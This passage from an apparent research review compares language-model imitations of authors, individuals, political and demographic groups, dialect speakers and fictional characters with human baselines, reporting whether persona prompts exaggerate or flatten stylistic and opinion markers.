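Radu Albala's fake ending to Caragiale's novel allows a direct comparison between models and a skilled human imitator. Dinu, Florescu and Dinu, in *Analyzing Large Language Models’ pastiche ability*, gave six models of the 2024 generation the unfinished novel and asked each to continue it at about the length of Albala's version. They scored how well each continuation matched the novel's use of function words such as "of" and "but". Albala scored 0.66, and the models scored between 0.47 and 0.63. The best model came within 0.03 of Albala, a gap that may not mean much with only one text from each writer.

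Like a distance, that score shows no direction, but Dinu and colleagues also published rates for individual features, and some of these do.

| Feature, per 100 words | Caragiale | Albala | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 to 5.7 |
| Commas | 11.0 | 12.2 | 6.3 to 10.0 |
| Words about insight, such as "know" | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 to 9.2 |
| Words about perception, such as "see" | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 7.1 |

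All six models used fewer conjunctions and commas than Caragiale, who was known for elaborate sentences. Albala used conjunctions at almost exactly Caragiale's rate, even though the earlier study had told the two writers apart by their rankings of common words. The models also used more words about insight than Caragiale, and two of them used more than three times as many. They may have exaggerated the mood of a mystery novel, or they may write that way in any story. Without rates for other Romanian fiction to compare against, there is no way to tell which.

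The models also missed some obvious features. Caragiale used many archaic word forms and sprinkled his novel with French, Latin and German. The models used modern forms, and only two included any foreign phrases (Gemini added some French and Claude a single Latin phrase). The human evidence had suggested that imitators would overdo features they can add one at a time, but most of the models left out French phrases, which are about as easy to add as any feature.

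WizardLM used so much figurative language that its writing seemed forced to Dinu and colleagues, though they thought ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handled Caragiale's metaphors well. All six models made grammatical mistakes in Romanian, so they might imitate writers better in English.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, has been tested on imitating writers of English fiction. It wrote nine short stories in its own style, nine after being told only to imitate Ernest Hemingway, and nine with a 15,000-word excerpt from *The Old Man and the Sea* in the prompt. It did the same for Mary Shelley, with an excerpt from *Frankenstein*. The table uses GPT-4o's own style as the norm.

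| Marker | Model's own style | Target | k, name only | k, with excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelley, words per sentence | 15.0 | 41.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Shelley, letters per word | 4.72 | 4.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Hemingway, letters per word | 4.72 | 3.84 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Hemingway, different words (% of each 1,000) | 44.0 | 34.6 | −0.40 | 0.14 |
| Hemingway, words per sentence | 15.0 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

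Shelley's sentences are nearly three times as long as GPT-4o's, and even with 15,000 words of *Frankenstein* in its prompt, GPT-4o closed less than a fifth of that gap. The McCarthy volunteers might have missed such a feature through haste or inattention, but GPT-4o had the long sentences in its prompt, so there must be another reason its own stayed shorter.

Hemingway's short sentences are the only overshoot in the table, and also the feature that most people associate with him. The sentences in *The Old Man and the Sea* are, on average, less than one word shorter than GPT-4o's usual ones, and the model shortened its own by between one and a half and two words. The exaggeration is therefore small despite a k of 2.4. The imitation misses by just over one word per sentence, and a different Hemingway novel might have reversed the result.

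Hemingway repeats words a lot, but GPT-4o repeated them even less than usual when given only his name. With the excerpt, it repeated words more than usual, but still much less than Hemingway does.

### Exaggeration or habit

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The prompted models had a sample of the person's chats and access to memories drawn from their messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most convincing of these models and picked up abbreviations, casual phrasing and emoji. But all the prompted models were too enthusiastic, which made them easy to spot even when they used personal details well.

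Whether that enthusiasm counts as exaggeration depends on the person being imitated. Suppose 10% of an average person's messages contain an exclamation mark and 10% contain the abbreviation "u". The model is imitating two friends, one reserved and one effusive.

| Marker, per 100 messages | Norm | Friend | Model | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "u", either friend | 10 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Exclamation marks, reserved friend | 10 | 5 | 25 | −3 |
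| Exclamation marks, effusive friend | 10 | 15 | 25 | 3 |

The model behaves the same way with both friends, but someone who saw only the effusive friend's chats would conclude that it was caricaturing her. To tell whether a model is caricaturing someone or writing the same way for everyone, researchers need to have it imitate at least two people who differ on the marker and check whether the imitations differ too.

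*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compares real texts with imitations that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote between December 2024 and March 2025. The models wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a topic. A program that counts words in psychological categories scored the real texts and the imitations from 0 to 100 on qualities such as "authenticity", which is high for personal, self-revealing writing.

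The models made both Whitman and Wordsworth more confessional. Whitman's poems have a median authenticity of 60, and the imitations of him scored between 84 and 93. Wordsworth's poems have a median of only 26, but the imitations of him scored between 78 and 91, higher than the real Whitman. With Wordsworth's own poems as the norm, k for the Whitman imitations is between 1.7 and 1.9, which would suggest a caricature of Whitman if the models hadn't changed Wordsworth in the same way.

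Comparing the imitations with each other removes this shared excess. The real poets are 35 points apart on authenticity, whereas GPT-4o's two imitations are 8 points apart. Dividing the second gap by the first gives 0.22, so GPT-4o reproduced less than a quarter of the real difference. A ratio above 1 would mean the model had exaggerated the difference. The next table gives this ratio for every measure scored out of 100 on which the two poets or the two politicians are at least 14 points apart. "Clout" is the program's measure of how confident and authoritative a text sounds, and "analytic" measures formal, logical language.

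| Measure | Real gap | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, poets | 34.8 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Reading ease, poets | 15.5 | 1.59 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Analytic, politicians | 17.4 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Clout, politicians | 16.7 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| Reading ease, politicians | 14.9 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Nine of the fifteen results are between 0 and 1, so the models more often blurred the difference between two people than exaggerated it. Five are above 1, though one of those is close to an exact match. None of Claude's results exceeded 1, and on reading ease it reversed the difference between the poets. The results are rough because they are based on differences between medians, but they don't suggest that models exaggerate everything.

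The table leaves out emotional tone because Trump's and Obama's real tweets had the same median score, 20.23, so there was no gap to divide by. Higher scores are more positive, and every model still made Obama more positive than Trump. Gemini's imitations had the largest gap, with a median of 3 for Trump and 89 for Obama. A reader who expects an angry Trump and a hopeful Obama would probably find both imitations convincing.

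The medians may be identical because the typical tweet from either man contains no emotional words, so the program gives it a default score. If so, Gemini made both men too emotional and gave each the kind of emotion that people associate with him, which is the closest to a caricature in Alsadhan's results. GPT-4o and Claude made both men more positive than they are in their real tweets. The topics may have contributed, since the models tweeted only about economics and healthcare, while the real tweets may also have covered duller subjects.

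### Habits that survive imitation

Some of a model's habits persist whoever it imitates. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of private individuals. In all three genres, its versions used a wider variety of words and were less repetitive than the target's real writing. When the researchers compressed the texts, as a zip file does, GPT-4o's versions shrank less than the originals, a sign that they were less repetitive.

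People reuse words and phrases without noticing, and this repetition is a good example of a habitual marker that models miss. In both the Hemingway stories and the Amazon reviews, the models repeated themselves less than the writers they imitated. In the Hemingway case, where the model's own style is known, its vocabulary was already more varied than Hemingway's before it tried to imitate anyone.

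Alsadhan also found that imitations of Obama and Trump were more predictable than their real tweets to GPT-2, an older language model. He measured this with perplexity, a score that is lower for more predictable text. Obama's real tweets had a median of 64, while the imitations had medians between 18 and 28. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a text can avoid repeating itself and still be predictable if each new word is the one a language model would expect next.

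Claude's poems in the styles of Whitman and Wordsworth were about as unpredictable as each poet's originals, although Alsadhan describes low perplexity as a general feature of the imitations.

Claude's poems had a different weakness, a limited vocabulary that shows only when many of them are read together. Its 300 Whitman imitations contain about 3,300 different words, against roughly 7,400 in 300 of Whitman's own poems of similar total length. A single imitation might still pass for Whitman. Claude could have a narrow idea of Whitman and draw on it every time. But its Wordsworth imitations were just as narrow, so the cause could also be a limit on its vocabulary in any poem.

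Models may also remain too enthusiastic when they imitate a writer. Zeng and Nini describe earlier work by Thompson and Ishihara, who asked ChatGPT to imitate the writers of product reviews and found that it reverted to its own hyperbolic vocabulary. The models in the texting experiment were too enthusiastic in the same way. Both results involve older models, and neither includes a count of enthusiastic words for the people being imitated, so it is hard to say how large the excess was or whether it is smaller in newer models.

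### Software and friends as judges

Zeng and Nini prompted GPT-4o to imitate individual writers and tested the results on six programs that check authorship. Most of the time, the programs correctly rejected the target writer as the author. More elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over a one-sentence request. Some programs rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On emails, one program's rate of correct rejections was 69 percent higher for the imitations than for human writing.

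That program belongs to the same family as the network that Gupta and Ishihara used, so the two studies are not fully independent. But both found that a model's imitation of someone can look less like that person's writing than a stranger's writing does. Zeng and Nini suggest that the programs may be partly detecting machine writing, which is unusually varied, rather than the absence of the target's style.

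An imitation can use a feature as often as the original writer does, giving a k of 1, and still be distinguishable by how it uses that feature. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his emails from hers because he put the semicolons in different grammatical positions.

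Friends and relatives judge imitations differently from software. In the texting experiment by Shi and colleagues, people took GPT-4o for their acquaintance in 5 percent of conversations and Claude in 25 percent. Models further trained on the person's messages did better, at up to 44 percent. People recognized the real person 71 percent of the time, so they often mistook someone they knew for a machine.

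In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two candidates. Their system used Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate one of the researchers, drawing on a decade of his private messages, a personality test, an autobiography and a description of his writing style. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part. Judges picked the system over a friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the man himself over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance, so they don't show that the system was as convincing as he was.

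Wellyanto and colleagues measured only these judgments, not the features of the messages. But they had first run the game with thirty people and no AI, and asked the players what they had relied on. Most groups mentioned word choice, typos and unusual spellings, and signs of being organized or sociable. These are salient markers, and the players identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, again a result that chance could explain. If people who know each other well have this much trouble with a human impostor, a model could probably fool some of them while getting the habitual markers wrong, as Albala's ending did with the experts on Caragiale.

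## How prompted models exaggerate characters and social groups

Many persona prompts describe a category of person, such as a conservative or an 80-year-old, or a role in a story, such as a villain, rather than a named individual. Researchers use prompts about categories of people to simulate voters and survey respondents, because recruiting real ones is slow and expensive. A group is more complicated to imitate than a single writer because its members differ. A model can match the group's average but make its members too similar, or it can vary them realistically around the wrong average.

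### Caricature without a human baseline

CoMPosT, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, looks for caricature by comparing a model's outputs with one another. For example, the model writes 100 online comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person. It also writes default-persona outputs, which are comments on the same topic as "a person", with no identity given. It then writes default-topic outputs, which are comments as a nonbinary person with no topic given, to show what the model associates with the persona alone.

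The method then tests for individuation. Software turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns from 80 percent of the comments to distinguish those written as a nonbinary person from those written as "a person", then sorts the remaining 20 percent. If it does no better than chance, the simulation can't be a caricature, because nothing in it sets the persona apart.

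To measure exaggeration, the method finds the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic outputs, such as words about identity, and those that are significantly more common in the default-persona outputs, such as words about laptops. It represents each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. The cosine similarity between a comment and this axis measures how far the comment leans toward the persona. With c as the average similarity for a set of comments, the exaggeration score is

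score = (c of the simulation − c of the default persona) / (c of the default topic − c of the default persona)

A score of 0 means the comments are no more about the persona than comments written as "a person", and a score of 1 means they are as much about the persona as if the prompt did not mention computers. In the examples Cheng and colleagues print, GPT-4 wrote about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when imitating a nonbinary person, but about computers when imitating "a person".

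This formula has the same form as the exaggeration ratio k, with "a person" as the norm. Its target, though, is the model's own idea of a nonbinary person rather than data from real nonbinary people. A high score therefore shows that the persona has displaced the topic, but not that real members of the group would have stayed closer to the topic.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with fourteen identities, defined by race or ethnicity, gender, political ideology or age, in simulated forum comments and interviews. The classifier could distinguish all of them. In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. The man and woman personas had the lowest scores.

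Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and religion produced the most caricature. When the researchers tried health topics at five levels of detail, caricature scores fell as the topic became more specific, probably because a narrow question leaves less room to talk about oneself.

A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, but their comments still contained gender stereotypes. For example, when prompted to write a comment as a woman, with no topic given, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner.

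### A thousand voters on X

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, added the human baseline that CoMPosT lacks. They picked 1,186 people with at least 50 posts in a collection of X posts about the 2024 U.S. presidential election, and had models reply to the same posts that these people had replied to. They tested a larger and a smaller model each from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek.

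One prompt gave the model only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The other gave the user's name, bio and 30 tweets instead. Among the replies that a classifier labeled as Democratic, the table shows how many contained an emoji or a hashtag.

| Writer | Emoji, leaning only | Emoji, with tweets | Hashtag, leaning only | Hashtag, with tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
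| Real users | 13% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 32% | 35% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 11% | 63% | 51% | 32% |
| Mistral, large | 26% | 51% | 34% | 51% |
| Mistral, small | 87% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| DeepSeek, large | 39% | 66% | 83% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, small | 39% | 59% | 70% | 66% |

The models greatly overused both markers, but only the hashtags clearly exaggerate partisanship. Among real users, emoji were about as common in neutral replies (11 percent) as in Democratic ones (13 percent). The models overused them in both, as in the cartoons Perkins imagined where every nose gets longer. When the prompt included the user's tweets, between 22 and 67 percent of the models' neutral replies had an emoji.

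Hashtags are more common in real partisans' replies than in neutral ones, but models exaggerate the difference. Among real replies, 3.7 percent of Democratic ones and 0.9 percent of neutral ones contained hashtags, a gap of about 3 percentage points. When the prompt included tweets, the models' gaps were 11 to 44 points, roughly 4 to 15 times as large.

Models could exaggerate individual symbols even more. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in the large DeepSeek model's replies as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 or 15 times as often. But the model slightly underused the partisan hashtags #kamalaistheproblem and #oldmantrump.

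The models also took sides more often than people did. In Nudo and colleagues' counts, 48 percent of human replies were classed as neutral, compared with 7 to 36 percent of the models' replies when the prompt included tweets. When the large DeepSeek model imitated users whose tweets were neutral overall, 71 percent of its replies were neutral if the prompt gave only the users' leaning, and 13 percent were neutral if it included their tweets.

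Richer context can make a model's imitation both more consistent and more exaggerated. For users on the right, adding tweets to the prompt raised DeepSeek's share of replies matching their politics from about 45 percent to 95 percent. Nudo and colleagues measured consistency by scoring each reply as −1, 0 or +1, halving its distance from the user's own category, and subtracting the average from 1. A Republican who stays neutral in half of his replies and supports his party in the rest scores 0.75. A model that imitates him but supports the party every time scores 1, so it counts as more consistent than he is even though it exaggerates his partisanship. With tweets in the prompt, most of the models were more consistent than real partisans by this measure, though Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the human level.

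Toxicity also rose with context. Nudo and colleagues used Perspective API, a program that scores comments from 0 to 1 for rudeness or disrespect. About 5 percent of human replies scored above 0.6. The models' replies rarely did when the prompt gave only the user's leaning, but the two Google models exceeded the human rate once the prompt included the tweets.

To see whether models were copying each user's usual tone, the researchers ranked every generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. If the models matched that tone, their replies should be more toxic than the median tweet about half the time. Nearly all the models exceeded the median more often than that, and Gemma 3's replies were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt. Some of this excess may arise because replies in an argument may be ruder than other tweets, and the researchers didn't rank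 the users' real replies for comparison.

Richer context exaggerated only some features. In the table, including tweets in the context raised emoji use in five of the six models but lowered hashtag use in four. It also brought the models' use of @-mentions closer to people's, though no model exceeded 74 percent. @-mentions appear in 98 percent of real Democratic replies, probably because X adds them automatically.

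The models' vocabulary also became more realistic, but a large collection of their replies was still more repetitive than a human collection of the same size, even though a few replies contained more varied words than a few human ones. Claude's Whitman poems had the same weakness. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured users on the right more than those on the left. They studied only political posts, so their results may not apply when the same people discuss other topics.

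### Taking the politics out of a persona

If detail about a person's politics makes a simulation more partisan, removing that detail should make it less partisan. Michailidis and Santos (2026) tested this in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. They filled a simulated social network with 500 personas built from answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose what each persona would share and whom it would follow.

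One persona was a 32-year-old data analyst from California who loved Joe Biden, scientists and journalists and hated Donald Trump and the NRA. The researchers first removed these lists of loves and hates, then the party identity, and then the past votes. The remaining text still described the persona as liberal or conservative and named the national problems it cared about. They ran each version ten times.

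Michailidis and Santos measured segregation with the E-I index, which is the number of links between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. It is −1 when nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 when half of the links cross party lines. In real Twitter data, 20 to 33 percent of follows crossed party lines, which gives an index of −0.6 to about −0.34. They report that the full personas formed almost no cross-party links.

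Removing the lists and the party identity raised the index significantly, and removing past votes raised it further. But when the researchers removed the same statements from the public bios and left them in the prompts, nothing changed significantly. So the segregation came mostly from each persona's own instructions, not from its reaction to other people's profiles.

The prompts themselves may have exaggerated respondents' views. The researchers wrote "You love X" for anything a respondent had rated above 90 out of 100. A voter who rates scientists 91 hasn't said that this feeling determines whom they follow online. These results are preliminary, and a network with more cross-party links isn't necessarily more realistic in other ways.

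Other kinds of detail can make personas less exaggerated. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their values, their skills and their hopes. They put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which answered as people of the same races. The models' most distinctive words for Hispanic personas included "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother), while Hispanic participants more often used words such as "work", "people" and "good".

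The models also exaggerated the differences between racial groups. On a measure of how far each group's answers differed from those of the whole collection, people averaged 0.105. The models averaged 0.453 when the prompt gave only a race, and 0.314 when it added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The added details cut the models' excess over people by about 40 percent. A prompt that mentions a job and a spouse gives a model more to write about than race, whereas 30 political tweets give it mostly politics.

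Part of the remaining excess may come from the models' prompts, which opened with the persona's race. Nothing in the survey encouraged people to mention theirs. If it had, they might have used "heritage" more often too.

Too much detail can make different personas harder to distinguish. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, the average distance between personas simulated by one Qwen model fell from 14.4 with prompts that gave only age and gender to 5.9 with the fullest descriptions. So whether more context exaggerates a persona probably depends on what the context contains.

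### Groups that are too far apart or too uniform

Studies of simulated groups often use "caricature" for three different errors. The model can get the group's average wrong, make its members too similar, or put too many markers of the group into each reply. The first two are easy to confuse in survey results. In this invented example, five Democrats and five Republicans rate their support for a climate law from 0 to 10.

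| Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between averages | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Averages pushed apart | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 82% |
| Both averages shifted upward | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 33% |
| Variety lost | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 100% |

Only the simulation that pushes the averages apart exaggerates the difference between the parties. When both averages shift upward, the gap between them stays accurate, even though the answers are wrong. When the simulation gives everyone in a party the same answer, both parties' averages are accurate, but party predicts every answer perfectly. A researcher who looked only at how much party explains would wrongly conclude that this last simulation exaggerates the most.

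These numbers can't show whether a model uses too many markers per reply. A simulated Democrat could support the climate law exactly as much as a real one and still mention the party in every post. The excess hashtags on X are an error of this kind.

Current models get both the average and the variety of people's answers wrong. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to U.S. surveys and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. They simulated three surveys with each of the two open models and one with GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that they tested in October 2026. In the table, 1 is the human value.

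| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |

All three models exaggerated the gap between the parties and made members of the same party too similar. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, so the problem hasn't disappeared in more capable models. But it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models answered them separately, and seeing its earlier answers may have made its responses more uniform.

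The last row of the table shows that simulated people are also too ideological. Views on climate policy predict views on health care for veterans only weakly among real voters, but much more strongly among simulated ones. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found the same tendency in 28 models, whose answers to 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's were.

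People sometimes exaggerate the gap between parties too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats averaged 4.15 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes and Republicans averaged 3.73. Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16, which implies a gap nearly five times the real one. But Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, which implies a gap about half the real size. A simulated gap of 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one is an error, but a smaller one than some people would make.

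Some shifted averages do not come from exaggeration. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared people's reports of how many Democrats and Republicans they knew with the social networks that models invented for them. All the models gave Hispanic respondents, people aged 45 to 59 and college graduates too few Democratic contacts. Larger and smaller models made much the same errors.

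Making the model's choices more random can make a simulated group look more varied, but it can also make its members too inconsistent. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked a survey question twice. When Bang and colleagues raised the randomness, told the model that people hold mixed views or added life stories, the simulated Qwen respondents became only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real ones over ten days, so the group looked more varied because its members kept changing their answers. More randomness doesn't reliably correct exaggerated averages either. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), a study of simulated polls in which participants read a briefing, partisan personas overshot slightly more when the researchers raised the randomness of a Gemini model.

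Bang and colleagues had more success by giving each persona lasting reasons to differ from its party. They assigned it a level of interest in politics, priorities among values such as security and tradition, and specific issues on which it disagreed with its party. Personas with less interest in politics disagreed more often, as real voters with less interest do. After further statistical corrections based on real survey totals, these personas had more realistic patterns of opinion than any equally consistent alternative, at least on the open models. Their errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partly.

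### Accurate averages and missing individuals

A simulation can also look accurate because it predicts what most people would say. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this by subtracting the average human answer to each question from every real and simulated answer, leaving only how far each person differs from the average. They then measured how much of this individual variation the model's predictions explained.

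In the study that the paper's first version focused on most, the predictions explained 3.05 percent of the variation. The benchmark, based on how consistently people repeat their own answers, was 53.6 percent. The current version reports 1.8 to 10.8 percent across four collections of surveys and experiments, and raises the benchmark to 61.2 percent.

The personas did carry some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the predictions among participants 10,000 times, the variation explained never rose above 0.03 percent. But in all four collections, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

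Most of the variation the models missed is in how people answer particular questions. In the data behind the 61.2 percent benchmark, 6.4 points came from a person's general tendency to give high or low answers, and the other 54.8 came from how that person felt about particular questions. A person's answers from an earlier survey recovered 58 percent of this question-specific variation, while a model working from a description of the person recovered about 10 percent. Knowing that someone is a religious engineer from Ohio, for example, doesn't reveal which of their opinions are unusual for someone like them.

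These errors aren't evidence of exaggeration. In three of the four collections, the typical spread of simulated answers was only 50 to 65 percent of the human spread, so the simulated people clustered too close to the average. A simulated Republican may be more typical than any real one without being more extreme than the average Republican.

Bang and colleagues cite earlier findings, including those of Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), that models flatten or caricature groups, but flattening and caricature can occur separately. In the answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected from prompts that gave only a race, simulated white people were 88 percent as varied as real ones, while simulated Asian, Hispanic and Native American people were only about 60 percent as varied.

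Asking a model for a whole group's answers may work better than having it simulate the group's members one at a time. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, researchers at the survey company Prolific compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans. Demographic personas produced three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for the overall result.

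### Dialects

Dialects allow a more direct test of exaggeration, because linguists have recorded how often real speakers use particular grammatical features. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared 272 recorded interviews with interviews written by three models. Each model wrote 1,000 interviews, speaking as African American men and women from the same cities.

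Most of the counted features don't occur in standard American English, so the norm is close to zero and k reduces to the model's rate divided by the human rate.

| Feature | Example | k, Gemma 2 | k, Llama 3 | k, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | "I ain't doing all that" | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| Multiple negatives | "I don't never have no problems" | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Habitual "be" | "He be doing too much" | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
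| Completed "done" | "I done lost my wallet" | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma and Llama used "ain't", which almost every English speaker would recognize as nonstandard, too often and the other three features too rarely. Habitual "be" is less obvious to outsiders because it has a precise meaning. "He be working" means he usually works, not that he is working now. The pattern fits the idea that imitators overuse features that are noticeable and easy to insert, while neglecting grammar.

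GPT-4o-mini underused every dialect feature in the table, but the interview prompt asked for an African American speaker without mentioning a dialect. Many African Americans wouldn't use much dialect with an interviewer, so the model may have imitated a speaker who uses little of it. When another prompt asked for tweets in African American Vernacular English, Gemma matched real tweets almost exactly on "done" (k = 0.99) and came fairly close on habitual "be" (0.81).

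The count for "ain't" is also the most trustworthy, because the software only had to find a particular word. The software that detected multiple negatives was 97 percent accurate on a small test set, but only about 5 percent of the human sentences had multiple negatives, so a program that never detected any would have been about 95 percent accurate.

Caricature appeared more clearly in the life stories. Dunlap and McCoy read ten of each model's interviews and repeatedly found absent fathers, gangs, poverty, and escapes through basketball or the military. Real speakers tell some of these stories too, and the researchers didn't count how many. But the generated interviews were so alike that whole phrases recurred.

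Readers have found dialect from similar models convincing. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The participants rated the continuations by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral as about as authentic as the human ones, and neither mocking nor offensive.

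Imitation was probably easier than in Dunlap and McCoy's experiment because the models had two to five examples of authentic speech to follow, and because they continued what a real person had begun to say instead of inventing a life story. The ratings show that a model can write in a dialect without seeming to caricature its speakers. They don't prove that the grammar was accurate, because readers may overlook a missing habitual "be".

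### Fictional roles

When models play fictional characters, researchers complain more often that they underplay a character than that they exaggerate one. According to *ArcANE* (2026), a widely reported failure is that models gradually stop following a persona and give generic replies, even when the description is still in the prompt. Villains are particularly difficult. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models often fail to play them convincingly, since the role may require deceit, selfishness or cruelty.

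Models also find it hard to portray people who are unpleasant in ordinary ways. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models contrasting personalities and tested them with questionnaires, essays, social media posts and conversations. The models portrayed happy people and particular occupations consistently, but had trouble staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic.

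But consistency is an ambiguous measure of success. One small Llama model playing happy or sad people expressed the right mood so reliably that it received a perfect score. Real happy people have bad days, and a persona that mentions being happy in every post would show the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues found. Reusens and colleagues had no human baseline, so they couldn't tell when the models were too consistent.

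Some characters sound artificial because a model's general habits show through. In one example from *PersonaArena* (2026), a test of role-play, a man named Henry Long is supposed to sound practical but talks about foot-tapping that "fades into the room's calibrated rhythm." A judge marked the line down as too literary for him. If Henry had been a poet, the same line might have looked like a caricature of poets.

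In the test, models also did best with characters who had a recognizable identity and a clear way of showing their feelings, such as a musician or a visibly anxious woman. Vivid roles may be easier to play, but judges may also mistake exaggeration for good acting. Researchers could check this with characters from novels by counting the catchphrases, hesitations and insults in a character's original dialogue and comparing them with the model's, as they have counted the habits of real speakers.

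## Why a persona prompt can produce exaggeration

Pre-training teaches a model to match the frequencies in text, so a model that had learned its target perfectly and sampled from its own predictions would have an average k of 1 on every marker. Exaggeration may arise because the model learned a distorted picture of the target, or because the prompt calls for more than an accurate imitation. The software that picks each word may also alter the model's probabilities, and in a long conversation the model's earlier replies may make the persona more exaggerated. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more directly than others.

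### Overweighting distinctive traits

People who think about a group tend to remember what sets it apart, even if most members lack it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a mathematical model of this habit on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They call a trait representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group, and they measure this with a ratio:

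R = P(trait given group) / P(trait given others)

About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. If the figure for everyone else is 2 percent, R is 10/2, or 5, for red hair and 90/98, or 0.92, for all other colors together. Red hair is the most representative color for the Irish, though about 90 percent of them don't have it.

One version of the model turns the ratio into a belief by multiplying each trait's true share of the group by R^θ and rescaling the results to add up to one. θ sets the strength of the distortion, and at θ = 0 the belief is accurate. At θ = 1, red hair gets 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and other colors get 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83. Someone with that distortion would guess that 38 percent of Irish people are red-haired (0.50 / 1.33). With everyone else as the norm, k is (38 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 4.5.

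If language models do something similar, they should exaggerate real differences rather than invent them, and the distortion should depend on the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues confirmed the second prediction in people. They showed participants the same group of everyday objects beside one of two comparison groups, and participants' estimates shifted toward whatever distinguished the objects from the comparison group they saw.

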